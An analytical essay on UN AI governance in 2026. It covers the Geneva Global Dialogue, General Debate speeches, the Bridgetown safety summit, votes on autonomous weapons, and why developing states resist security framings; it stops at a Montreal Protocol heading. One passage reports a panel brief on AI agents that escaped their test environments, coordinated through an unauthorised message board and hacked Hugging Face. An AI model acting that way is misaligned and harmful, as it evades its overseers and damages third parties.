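The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after six months of thematic, regional and virtual consultations (International Telecommunication Union, 2026). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Guterres later said it was the first discussion of AI for 111 of these countries. He was presumably comparing it with summits and clubs such as the G7, because every UN member could take part in the General Assembly's work on the 2024 resolutions.

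The co-chairs were Rein Tammsaar of Estonia and Egriselda López of El Salvador, who also chairs the UN's new mechanism on cyber security. López described many states as "eager to finally have a say", in the UN's transcript of the *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The meeting did not aim at a treaty, as The News International's *UN Chief warns AI is outpacing the world's ability to govern it* (2026) noted. Its product was an 18-page summary in which the co-chairs recorded where they thought opinions were converging. The UN technology office's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives four areas:

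- AI has great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Everyone involved must consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and in particular protect children.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to cooperate because every country belongs to it.

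None of the four covers tests, limits or reporting rules for frontier models. A summary by two co-chairs also doesn't bind anyone, and it tends to leave out what delegations disagreed about. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that including every country makes the forum legitimate but makes substantive agreement harder.

The panel's scientists were blunter than the governments, warning in their preliminary report to the Dialogue that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities, according to IISD. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, add that the panel also presented evidence of harm to children and women and of damage to democratic institutions. In September the panel published a brief on AI agents that act against their developers' intentions.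 The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts the brief's main example, the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the company. The Assembly's own panel is thus studying loss of control over AI, although governments did not make it one of their areas of convergence.

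Campaigners from developing countries wanted much more from Geneva. In APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), two coalitions asked governments to apply the climate treaties' principle of common but differentiated responsibilities to AI, hold companies to account, and build public computing capacity. They argued that the South supplies the minerals, energy and poorly paid labour behind AI but has no power over it. They did not explain how to divide the responsibilities. Climate negotiators can use past emissions as a rough measure of each country's responsibility, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent for AI.

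### The fund, and two offers from Asia

Guterres used the Dialogue to announce several initiatives, including a Global Fund for AI and a network for exchanging help with capacity-building. *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* (Schoemaker, 2026) reports that more than twenty countries have nominated centres for the network. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has supported the fund, which would have three billion dollars but was still a proposal in November 2026. Poorer states have heard similar promises in the talks on cyber security, where they obtained a portal to match requests with offers of help and a decision to keep discussing a fund.

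Developing countries also host AI meetings. India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the fourth in a series that Britain began at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the first in a developing country. Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit and invited only about thirty governments. India invited many more and emphasized access to AI and its practical uses, although France had already moved the series away from safety the year before. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the voluntary closing declaration. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes how a group of researchers and campaigners, many from developing countries, carried proposals from New Delhi to Geneva.

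The China-led World AI Cooperation Organization began in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 members, including Pakistan. Xi Jinping opened the conference at which China presented it. Schoemaker describes it as a body for cooperation rather than for making rules. Even if all 29 members belonged to the G77, they would make up less than a quarter of it. Most developing states have so far declined or delayed joining, though they may be waiting to see what the organisation provides.

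The American alternative is Pax Silica, a coalition on chips, computing and critical minerals that admits countries according to their geopolitical alignment. In The Global's *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026), Schoemaker argues that poorer states are in effect being asked to choose a patron, and recommends that they collaborate regionally instead. He works on technology for the UN's university, so he has some stake in the universal forum he prefers. But he has a fair point that countries outside Pax Silica and the Chinese body have no right to take part in either, since each decides who joins, while they can speak at the Dialogue by right. In July, Uruguay told the Dialogue on behalf of the G77 that the next divide would "increasingly be about access to the capacity to shape technology".

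### The General Debate of September 2026

In the annual speeches to the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of the 194 speakers mentioned AI, up from five delegations four years earlier, but they wanted quite different things. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects the main passages.

The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, said that AI would affect every state and must therefore be governed by "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, made the same demand for Africa. He linked it to the continent's critical minerals, as did the Congolese prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, who mentioned cobalt. Minerals may give these countries more leverage than Indonesia had with its virus samples, because mineral deposits, unlike viruses, do not spread to other countries.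 But battery makers use far more cobalt than chipmakers do, so withholding it would hurt car companies before it hurt AI companies.

India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, spoke of "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem", including by developing its own models to suit national goals. He also promised to make AI part of India's partnerships with the global South. India has the engineers and the market to plausibly aim to develop its own models, and it would have more to lose than Barbados from a rule on who may train large models.

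Nigeria objected to the emphasis on danger. Vice-President Kashim Shettima, reading President Bola Tinubu's statement, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He accepted that people could use AI to wage war, but stressed what it could do for health care, schools and farms. Tinubu's government had endorsed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union warned of possible catastrophic harm from frontier AI. Nigeria may have changed its mind since then, but more probably it still accepts that the risk exists and doesn't want it to dominate the agenda. President Trump went much further in the same week, calling the concerns a "hoax", according to a Reuters report in Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

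Among the G77 members in Jahangir and Hendrix's collection, Argentina came closest to rejecting rules altogether. President Javier Milei promised "the commitment to not regulate preemptively", limited liability for companies that use AI agents, and tax incentives. By contrast, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye, which is not a G77 member, said a UN convention on AI was long overdue.

The most common theme was access. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, did not want the digital divide to become an AI divide, and asked for technology transfer, training and affordable technology. Suminwa said almost the same thing. Few of the passages concern how to test or restrain the most powerful systems. This doesn't prove indifference, because leaders with fifteen minutes to cover their whole foreign policy will naturally choose what matters most at home.

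### The Bridgetown call

A small island state then hosted the summit that came closest to the subject of frontier safety. Barbados and the UN held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026. Guterres closed it by calling on governments to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". The proposal had six parts, which UN News lists in a report reprinted as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026):

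- shared safety measures;
- common approaches to testing;
- clear safeguards and standards;
- basic requirements on transparency;
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models;
- support so that every country can put these into practice.

The sixth part matters most to developing states. Under resolution 1540, the Security Council imposed duties first, and countries then had to look for help in carrying them out. The Bridgetown proposal included help from the start, though nobody attached a sum to it. The day before, the scientific panel had published a brief on capacity-building, which recommended that countries test AI systems in their own languages because models perform much worse and can be less safe in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. Running such tests benefits a government's own citizens and also gives it some of the skills it would need to check on an international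 agreement.

Mottley also agreed that a frontier laboratory should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She said it must be a condition of the sale that the buyer can end it. In June the United States had in effect used such a switch against foreign customers of Anthropic. Mottley wants small states to have one too, which fits the pattern from the talks on modified crops, where importing countries asked for controls that they would exercise themselves.

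A switch of this kind would protect Barbados from a product that misbehaves inside its own ministries or banks. It would do little about an agent that attacks from abroad, because the attacker has no supply contract to end. It would not work on a model that people have already downloaded and run on their own computers. Liability covers attacks from abroad better, if a court can establish whose agent attacked and make the company pay.

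It is unclear how much support the call drew. The host is the only government that UN News names as having joined it. President Emmanuel Macron sent a video message, but used it to promote France's own Paris Call. Microsoft's vice-chair, Brad Smith, said that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety, but also that it needed to spread more quickly in the global South. The call came mainly from Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, and a Secretary-General cannot open negotiations alone. A group of governments would have to put the proposal to the Assembly. They could also take it to the second Global Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Assembly has instructed that meeting's co-chairs to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities, which goes further than the summary from Geneva.

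A vote in the same week showed how easily AI governance divides the Assembly. In the Second Committee, which handles economic questions, Russia introduced a draft resolution that would affirm the UN's role in discussing non-military AI for development and covers support for the panel and the Dialogue. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Few G77 members could have objected to those aims, but at least 56 of the group's 134 members did not vote for the draft, since one of the 79 votes in favor was from Russia, which is not a member.

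States' explanations of their votes help account for this. The European Union complained that the draft prejudged next year's review of the Global Digital Compact, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand also objected mainly to the procedure. Paraguay again voted against. Mexico voted in favour but asked everyone to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured funding for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue. Cuba defended the text, saying developing countries needed a real role in creating AI and setting its rules. The vote total is close to those for China's peaceful-uses resolution in 2021 and Russia's cybercrime treaty in 2019. When either power sponsors a text that Western states oppose, many developing states avoid taking sides, even if they share the stated aim.

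### Autonomous weapons and military AI

The civilian resolutions do not cover military AI, so governments have taken it up in the First Committee. Developing states have been willing to call it a security threat there and to ask for binding limits. In 2018, the Non-Aligned Movement called for a treaty on autonomous weapons. More than thirty Latin American and Caribbean states did the same in Belén, Costa Rica, in February 2023, and West African governments followed in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024.

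The table gives the main votes, taken from UN General Assembly records, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, and Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

| Subject | Vote taken in | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| Autonomous weapons | General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
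| Autonomous weapons | General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| Military AI in general | First Committee, 2025 | 166 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in the command of nuclear weapons | First Committee, 2025 | 115 | 8 | 44 |

In 2026, 163 states supported the latest UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

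Support is nearly universal because the resolutions require little of governments. In the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, governments affirmed that international law applies to these weapons and urged negotiators in Geneva to finish the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). They also warned of an arms race and of the weapons reaching armed groups, a danger that several African governments had already raised in the Security Council. The resolution on nuclear command got 51 fewer votes than the one on military AI. Mexico was among its sponsors, according to NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025). The resolution concerns the arsenals of nine countries, and Arms Control Today's headline names the United States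 and Russia as opponents. The full Assembly adopted the resolution that December.

India was the most important developing state to vote against the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, in 2023. Russia, Belarus and Mali also voted no. India argued that the subject belonged in the Geneva talks, objecting to the Assembly as the forum, as it later did over climate change. The Geneva talks, like those under the UNFCCC, work by consensus, and they include the other military powers, which would have to accept the same limits. The Non-Aligned Movement called for a treaty despite disagreement from India, one of its largest members.

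The United States moved in the other direction. It voted for the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons and against the 2025 one.

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts landmines and bans blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to write, by consensus, the elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature", so it need not be binding. The group's Dutch chair has been revising a draft since 2024. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

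Guterres had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. In November he urged more than 120 governments, by video, to adopt a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" at the convention's review conference. They agreed only to further work, aiming to develop rules by 2028. Russia's opposition weakened the result, according to AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's version of the same report (2026) adds that the United States also resisted and that governments left open whether the rules will be binding. The talks are continuing, so *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) overstates the failure, but the consensus rule that let two countries weaken the text will still apply in 2028.

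Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could move the negotiation to the UN General Assembly, where they have the votes. Developing states have used this route before. In 2017, 122 countries, most of them developing, adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons at a conference convened by the Assembly. No country that has nuclear weapons has joined it. Russia and the United States would probably also stay out of an autonomous weapons treaty made this way, but developing states would still have a rule they had written, which they could cite against both countries.

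## What explains which states resist?

India voted against the Security Council's 2021 draft resolution on climate risk, which Niger had co-written and Kenya supported with open misgivings. All three belong to the Group of 77, so membership in the bloc can't explain which states resist. Concern about the Council's reach can't be the whole reason either, because in 2026 India also withheld its support when the General Assembly endorsed the International Court of Justice's opinion on climate change.

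Four explanations recur in the research and in diplomats' speeches. The table gives the pattern each one predicts and the kind of case that would count against it.

| Explanation | Predicted pattern | Contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from the Council's power | States without a permanent seat resist the Council, and relax once the subject moves to the Assembly | Resistance from permanent members, or in the Assembly |
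| Expected cost to development | States resist measures that would slow their growth or cut off technology, in any forum | Similar states, facing similar costs, that vote differently |
| Exposure to the harm | The states most at risk ask for security treatment | Exposed states that resist it |
| Alignment with a great power | States follow Russia, China or the United States, whatever the text contains | The same states supporting rival sponsors' texts |

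### Exclusion from the Council's power

*Who Securitizes?* (Arias 2022) tests the first explanation most directly. Arias argues that governments call an issue a security threat when this would give them control over it. The governments that suffer most from the problem are less likely to do so, because they would be handing the decisions to others. Arias used a machine-learning model to classify the speeches on climate change at the General Assembly's annual meetings from 1970 to 2014. According to a summary for Columbia SIPA, the Security Council's five permanent members were 5.4 percentage points more likely than other states to present climate change as a security matter, and small island states were 6.4 points less likely.

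The second figure can be true even though Pacific governments appealed to the Council for help in 2007. Any government may speak on any subject at the Assembly's annual meeting, whereas those that ask to speak in a Council debate on climate security already care about the issue. The small island group also includes Caribbean states such as Barbados, which wanted the climate treaties to remain the main forum.

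The figure for the permanent members is harder to interpret because it averages Britain, which called the first Council debate on climate, with Russia and China, which opposed the idea. All three would gain the same power from a larger Council mandate. Arias argues that permanent members also worry about the Council's legitimacy, and hold back when most other governments don't support them. But Russia vetoed the 2021 draft even though it had 113 co-sponsors, the second-highest number in the Council's history according to Buhaug, de Coning and von Uexkull (2023) in *Should the Security Council Engage with Implications of Climate Change?*

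Exclusion explains why developing states object to the forum much better than it explains why they object to the security frame. Mohan's *In Search of Consensus* (2024) uses the Council's open climate debates from 2007 to 2023 to assess how far each developing state accepted climate change as a security concern and how willing it was to let the Council deal with it. The Planetary Security Initiative (2025) summarises the result as growing agreement on the danger but still substantial resistance to the Council's involvement. The cyber talks fit this explanation too, since developing states, once they had seats, accepted rules that 20 governments had written.

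India is a hard case to explain, because it had a seat on the Security Council in 2021 and has an equal vote in the General Assembly. Its preference for the climate treaty talks suggests that it may care less about having a seat than about being able to block a decision. That would also explain why Russia favors consensus in the new cyber body.

### The cost to development

The cost of export controls does not fully explain which developing states resist. Support for China's resolutions on the peaceful uses of technology, which criticize export controls for holding developing countries back, grew from 78 votes in 2021 to 94 in 2022 and 105 in 2024 (SIPRI 2024), so the grievance is clearly real. But South Africa has always voted yes, India and Mexico have abstained, and between 2022 and 2024 Brazil moved to yes and Argentina to no. All five belong to at least one of the supplier clubs, and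 their costs from export controls can't differ by enough to explain their different votes.

The size of the costs is also unclear. The European Union told the First Committee in 2022 that the Secretary-General's report contained no evidence of "excessive or undue" controls, according to the United Nations. Other governments cite studies finding that countries that adopt export controls trade more in advanced goods. This correlation is weak evidence that controls increase trade, because countries that already trade in such goods have the most reason to set up controls and the officials to run them. SIPRI's researchers think that sanctions often obstruct transfers more than export controls do. Still, governments act on the costs they expect, and few have better figures.

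Costs explain resistance better where they differ a lot between states. Large or oil-exporting economies were the most reluctant to accept new climate duties, and grain exporters opposed strict rules on modified crops. Developing states are nearly unanimous in supporting rules that would mainly bind other states, such as those on autonomous weapons.

For AI, the best evidence comes from Africa. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, hand-coded 35 official speeches, press releases and statements from ten governments and the African Union, along with the national strategies of 13 countries and the Union's own. All 14 strategies scored high for their emphasis on development. On safety, six scored low, and only Morocco's and Nigeria's scored high. When governments discussed risk, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cyber security and lost jobs, and they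 said little about the concentration of power or increasingly capable frontier systems.

One possible explanation is that poor governments treat safety as a luxury and put it off. Iluobe and Selvan, who want more attention to safety, partly accept this but point out that several harms have already reached Africa. They also blame technology companies for influencing governments' priorities. Their results do not show that African governments oppose safety rules, though. A government that hardly mentions frontier risks may readily sign a treaty about them if the treaty requires little of it.

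### Exposure to the harm

Exposure to danger explains the most dramatic appeals to the Security Council. Niger faced armed groups, Tuvalu rising seas, and Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone Ebola. Rasheed (2023) argues that small islands' part in the Council's debate could help correct the concept of climate security by widening what counts as a threat.

But India, Pakistan and the Philippines are also badly exposed to floods, heat or storms, and all three have at some point wanted the Council kept out of climate policy. Governments do not seem to be divided over the danger itself, either. von Uexkull and Buhaug (2025), in *Scientific uptake in United Nations Security Council debates on climate change*, examined the Council's high-level debates from 2007 to 2022 and found that members increasingly accepted, as recent research does, that climate change can contribute to conflict in some circumstances.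 Prominent members still remained divided, and speakers seldom engaged with the science explicitly.

Scartozzi (2022), in *Climate Change in the UN Security Council*, ran an automated content analysis on about 83,000 Council documents from 2001 to 2021, then read selected speeches closely. According to NUPI's *Climate Change in the United Nations Security Council*, Scartozzi said in a talk that all the Council's members agreed that climate change may worsen security risks. If they all accept the danger, differences in exposure can't explain much of the dispute.

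Resistance seems to depend on whether the Council can offer something the exposed state wants. In 2014 it could call for doctors, and Niger hoped for help against insurgents. It had much less to give Bangladesh or India, which wanted money and emission cuts from rich countries.

Exposure to harm from AI may have some effect on a state's domestic AI policy. Altered audio clips and automated accounts inflamed ethnic tension during Kenya's 2022 election, and Iluobe and Selvan place Kenya among the governments that talk most about regulation. Exposure is less useful for predicting states' positions at the UN, since no state has an obvious reason to think it is safer than others from a system that escapes human control.

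### Alignment with a great power

General Assembly votes may seem like good evidence that alignment explains which states resist. Nurullayev and Papa (2023), in *Bloc Politics at the UN*, used 219,625 observations from 1991 to 2020 to study which side other states take when the United States disagrees with China and Russia. Wedel and Nurullayev (2026) report that countries generally vote closer to China than to the United States, largely because developing and emerging economies do.

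However, a developing country can vote with China most of the time without following its lead. China has courted the G77 for decades by supporting positions the group already held, and the United States often votes almost alone.

China's speeches on AI raise the same problem. In *Framing AI at the UN*, Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026) coded 794 speeches that Chinese diplomats gave at the UN in 2024 and 2025. Of the 412 links they found between AI and another theme, 40% were with development, 29.4% with governance and 13.1% with security. Development makes up about a third of everything they coded, so its link with AI is only a little stronger than one would expect. Governance makes up less than 8% and is heavily over-represented, while security makes up 23% and is under-represented. Compared with their other speeches, then, Chinese diplomats' speeches on AI are unusually concerned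 with who makes the rules. The G77's speeches on AI are too, and these data can't establish whether China took the theme from the G77 or the G77 took it from China.

A better test is how developing states vote when great powers sponsor competing texts. In 2018 most of them voted for both the Russian and the American texts on cyber security. The vote on Russia's text fell largely along regional lines, as APC observed, but the vote on the American one did not. The UN General Assembly then passed a follow-up to the American text, *Advancing responsible State behavior in cyberspace in the context of international security* (2019), by 163 votes to 10. In 2022 it passed a French-led proposal for a permanent cyber body, *Programme of action to advance responsible State behaviour* (2022), by 156 to 7. At least 97 of the 156 must have belonged to the G77, although Peace Magazine's *Cyber Tug of War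 at the UN* reports that Russia and its allies were unenthusiastic about the idea.

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the first sponsors of the two AI resolutions of 2024 divided roughly into North and South, with mostly developed countries behind the American text and mostly developing ones behind the Chinese text. By adoption, each had so many sponsors that at least 70 countries must have backed both.

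Some of the evidence for alignment is weaker than it looks. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *The Road Towards Cyber-Sovereignty Passes Through Africa* notes that the countries behind Russia's cybercrime resolution closely match the partners in China's Belt and Road Initiative, an infrastructure programme. But the programme has more than 120 partners, so almost any long list of developing countries would overlap with it. Lawfare explains the 2019 vote to start the cybercrime talks more convincingly, arguing that Russia was relentless and that many states saw no legitimate Western alternative.

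Alignment helps to explain which states change their votes. Nauru voted against China's peaceful-uses text in 2022 but for it in 2024, after breaking with Taiwan and recognising Beijing that January. Argentina went from abstaining to voting no after Javier Milei, who favours close ties with Washington, became president. Neither country's need for dual-use goods had changed much in those two years. Other switches may have more to do with drafting. The 2024 version criticised export controls more harshly, but it no longer asked the supplier clubs to be open to all states.

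Russia and China also disagree more than they used to. SCEEUS's *Friends Moving Apart?* reports that they cast opposing votes more often in the Assembly and have split in the Council on subjects that include emerging technology. When the First Committee voted on military AI in 2025, Russia and the United States both voted against, joined only by Burundi, Israel and North Korea, according to Arms Control Today.

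### What votes and speeches cannot show

Roll-call votes show how states voted but not why. A government may support a text because it believes in it or because a lender asked it to. It may also be logrolling, or trading votes across subjects, for example by backing a cyber resolution it barely cares about in return for support on fisheries. Atlantic Council's *How the US retreat from the UN endangers the future* suggests that China is eager to replace American help in exchange for UN votes. That is plausible, but the vote totals would look the same if G77 states voted with China because they agreed with it.

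Votes on Ukraine suggest that vote totals are not a direct measure of governments' views. Clingendael's *Behind the Ballots and the Bluster* (2026) finds that support for pro-Ukrainian resolutions fell from 141 votes after the 2022 invasion to 79 in December 2025. Hardly any government can have decided since 2022 that the invasion was lawful. Fatigue, changes in the texts and the new American position are all more likely reasons for the fall.

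Abstentions and absences are even harder to interpret. *Community Structure in the United Nations General Assembly* (2010), a study of voting networks, warns that yes votes dominate and that it is unclear how to treat an abstention without knowing its cause. SIPRI counts 15 countries as newly supporting China's text in 2024. Two of them, Guinea and Somalia, registered no vote in 2022, but they had probably just missed the vote, since China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says both co-sponsored the original text in 2021.

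Bochtler (2021), in *Authoritarian Member States of the UN*, treats co-sponsorship as a better sign of commitment than a vote because it demands more of a state. By that measure China's campaign has barely advanced, with 26 other co-sponsors in 2021 and 27 in 2024, though its votes rose by a third. States' conduct is better evidence than their votes or co-sponsorship. SIPRI's researchers note that many of the states that backed the resolutions or abstained have built national control systems that apply the supplier clubs' lists.

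Speeches are imperfect evidence for different reasons. *The United Nations Security Council at the Forefront of (Climate) Change?* (Hardt 2021) compared the positions of the Council's 2020 members and found that they used conflicting ideas of climate security, so two speakers who both say "security" may be asking for opposite things. What a state says can also vary with its audience. Ethiopia's AI strategy scored medium to high on safety in the African study, but its speeches scored low, and its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI".

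Counting mentions also exaggerates interest. Digital Watch (2023) found AI in 39 speeches at that year's General Debate, but all digital subjects made up 2.51% of the words. A vague speech may come from an understaffed mission rather than a reluctant government. UNIDIR (2026) attributes the more concrete discussion in the second round of open cyber talks partly to delegations' growing capabilities.

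### Is the resistance really "Southern"?

India and Brazil may speak over smaller states, since they have more diplomats and a few active members dominate the G77's drafting. Mohan concludes that the "Global South" is of limited use as a category here and that smaller coalitions, such as the island states, are more coherent. Abdenur (2021), in *Climate and Security*, likewise treats the South's unity as something to test rather than assume. But bigger states sometimes speak for others too. Ghana shared Brazil's view of the Council and AI, and many states shared Brazil's irritation at rival cyber resolutions in 2022. On export controls, some smaller states have gone further than India, which was still abstaining in 2024 when Botswana, the Maldives and Seychelles moved to voting yes. The risk that larger states speak over smaller ones is a good reason to distrust bloc statements, but not to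 dismiss the grievance they express.

Heras (2025) notes in *North-South relations, responsibilities and agendas in Earth System Governance* that the North-South division persists in negotiating blocs despite growing criticism of it. Developing states' blocs hold together well when they ask for money, training or a vote. They divide over emission duties, crop exports and nuclear weapons, where some members would lose more than others.

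Russia and China often lead the opposition, borrowing G77 arguments. But developing states have adopted only the parts of Russian and Chinese proposals that suited them, as with the open cyber forum and the cybercrime treaty that Russia had wanted.

*Rich states have also blocked binding rules.* The United States ended the talks on biological weapons inspections in 2001 and, according to Wired-Gov's *UN Norms*, caused the first UN expert group on cyber security to fail in 2004. Its delegation opposed the 2025 text on military AI as a step towards a regime "designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". This objection resembles those in G77 letters about the Security Council. Rich and developing states both dislike rules made by others, but they differ in what they can do about them. The United States can veto a Council resolution or stay out of a treaty. Botswana has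 to obey Council resolutions, and its suppliers may apply a treaty's rules even if Botswana stays out.

Wealthy governments do not all take the dangers of AI more seriously than poorer ones. *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI*, a 2023 collection, found surprisingly strong support for treating the risk as serious, and put Malta, an EU member, at the dismissive end.

*Some governments reject security language in UN debates but use it for their own national concerns.* In 2020 India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps, citing sovereignty and security. Egypt objected in 2007 to the Security Council taking up climate change. In 2020 it asked the Council to act on Ethiopia's dam on the Blue Nile, which Egypt's foreign minister called a potentially existential threat. Ethiopia replied that the African Union should handle the dispute.

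These cases are strong evidence against the claim that such governments object to security language on principle. They fit the claim about control fairly well, because a government that declares an emergency at home keeps the power that the declaration creates. Its citizens may need protection from that power.

### How well each explanation does

Exclusion is most useful for explaining objections to the forum, provided it means lacking control over the outcome and not just lacking a seat. Lack of a seat does not explain the objections of India, Russia and China.

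Expected cost best predicts objections to remedies, and which larger developing states keep resisting when others stop. It is a poor predictor when costs are small or unknown, so it can't explain the votes on export controls.

A state's exposure to a risk predicts whether it will accept the security frame, and whether it will ask for help when the Council has some to give. Exposure is a poor predictor of resistance, since many of the most exposed states resist.

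Of the four explanations, alignment is the weakest overall, because most developing states support texts from rival sponsors when they can. It does matter for governments that change patrons and for resolutions that force a choice between the great powers.

These judgements rest mostly on case comparisons. The explanations overlap because poorer states tend to be excluded, exposed and short of money at the same time. To separate them properly, a study would need to follow the same governments across votes on climate, cyber, biological and AI issues, and measure all four factors for each government.

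## Which framings have won the widest support?

The General Assembly adopted the UN cybercrime convention without a vote, but it had 75 signatories by 2026 and three ratifications after six months. Depending on the measure, the convention has the support of all states, a large minority or almost none. Any comparison of framings has the same problem, because governments rarely show their support for two texts in the same way.

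### Counting support

A government can join a consensus by staying silent. Voting yes requires more commitment, and co-sponsoring requires more still. Signing a treaty ends the bargaining and signals that the government intends to join. Ratification, often by a parliament, makes the treaty binding, but many governments never ratify.

Fewer countries have signed or joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons than voted to adopt it, and fewer still are bound by it. In 2017, 122 countries voted for adoption. By November 2026, 101 had signed or joined, but the treaty bound only 75 of them, according to the UN News report in allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026). Arms Control Association's *Nuclear ban treaty crosses majority threshold* (2025) reports that Ghana signed in September 2017 and was still promising to ratify in March 2025.

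Financial contributions are a better test of rich countries' support than ratification, because these countries often already meet a treaty's rules and can ratify it without changing much. Payments are also better evidence of support than pledges.

All of these figures measure breadth (how many governments support something), not stringency (how far a rule makes them change what they do). Many scholars have assumed that the more a treaty demands, the fewer members it attracts.

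Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, used 211 environmental treaties to test the usual view that more demanding treaties attract fewer members. They compared how many countries had ratified each treaty by 2006, allowing for its subject and how long it had been open. Treaties with numerical targets had about 30% fewer ratifications, as that view predicts, but monitoring and enforcement made no significant difference. Treaties that offered aid to developing countries had about seven and a half times as many ratifications as those without.

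That last figure probably overstates the effect of aid. Diplomats tend to include aid in treaties they want the whole world to join, whereas the comparison group appears to include narrow agreements, such as a European convention on transporting animals, that most governments elsewhere had no reason to ratify. The finding on monitoring is weakened by the possibility, which Bernauer and colleagues concede, that many monitoring clauses are too weak to deter states from joining. Negotiators may also have dropped the strictest proposals before the treaties were concluded, which would leave those proposals out of the data.

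*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of world trade rules, also notes that the few comparisons across treaties give little support to the supposed trade-off. It cites Gilligan's (2004) argument that no trade-off need exist if members can set their policies at different levels.

### Seven framings compared

The table gives the best showing for each framing in the cases so far, plus the ozone, landmine and nuclear treaties discussed below.

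| Framing | Widest support | What it required | Who opposed it or stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security threat, in the Assembly | Autonomous weapons, 2024: 166 votes to 3 | Further talks | Russia |
| Security threat, in the Council | Ebola, 2014: about 130 co-sponsors. Climate risk, 2021: 113 co-sponsors. Resolution 1540, 2004: all 15 members | Ebola: doctors, supplies and open borders. Climate: reports and training. Resolution 1540: binding laws and export controls in every state | Russia vetoed the climate draft and India voted against it |
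| Development and capacity | China's AI resolution, 2024: no vote, more than 140 sponsors | Nothing binding, no money | Nobody openly |
| Benefit-sharing | Pandemic Agreement, 2025: 124 votes to none | Sharing samples, data and medical products, once members agree on an annex | The United States; 11 states abstained |
| Legal accountability | Request for the climate opinion, 2023: no vote, more than 130 co-sponsors. Endorsement, 2026: 141 votes to 8 | No new duties and no assessment of individual states | The United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia opposed the endorsement; India abstained |
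| Humanitarian harm | Mine ban: 166 parties at its peak. Nuclear ban: 75 parties | Giving up the weapon entirely | The United States, Russia and China, in both cases |
| Precaution | Cartagena Protocol, 2000: adopted after the grain exporters won a lighter procedure | Notice of seed shipments, then a wait for consent | Five of the six exporters in the Miami Group |
| Scientific assessment | AI panel, 2026: 117 votes to 2 | Nothing | The United States and Paraguay |
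| Several at once | Montreal Protocol: 198 parties | Ending production and use of the listed chemicals | Nobody |

Popular framings may have won support only because they required little of governments. The two texts that passed without a vote, on AI capacity and on the request to the Court, contained no commitments that governments could later break. When a framing came with real duties, either it lost the support of the states those duties would have hurt most or, as with the Pandemic Agreement, the resulting text has yet to take effect.

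The two rows on security threats show why the table can't be read as a ranking of framings. Under the same framing, 166 governments voted for more talks about autonomous weapons, and 15 governments imposed export controls on all states. The export controls are the strictest text in the table apart from the bottom row and the two weapons bans, yet they needed the fewest supporters because the Security Council can bind states that never agreed.

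### The Montreal Protocol
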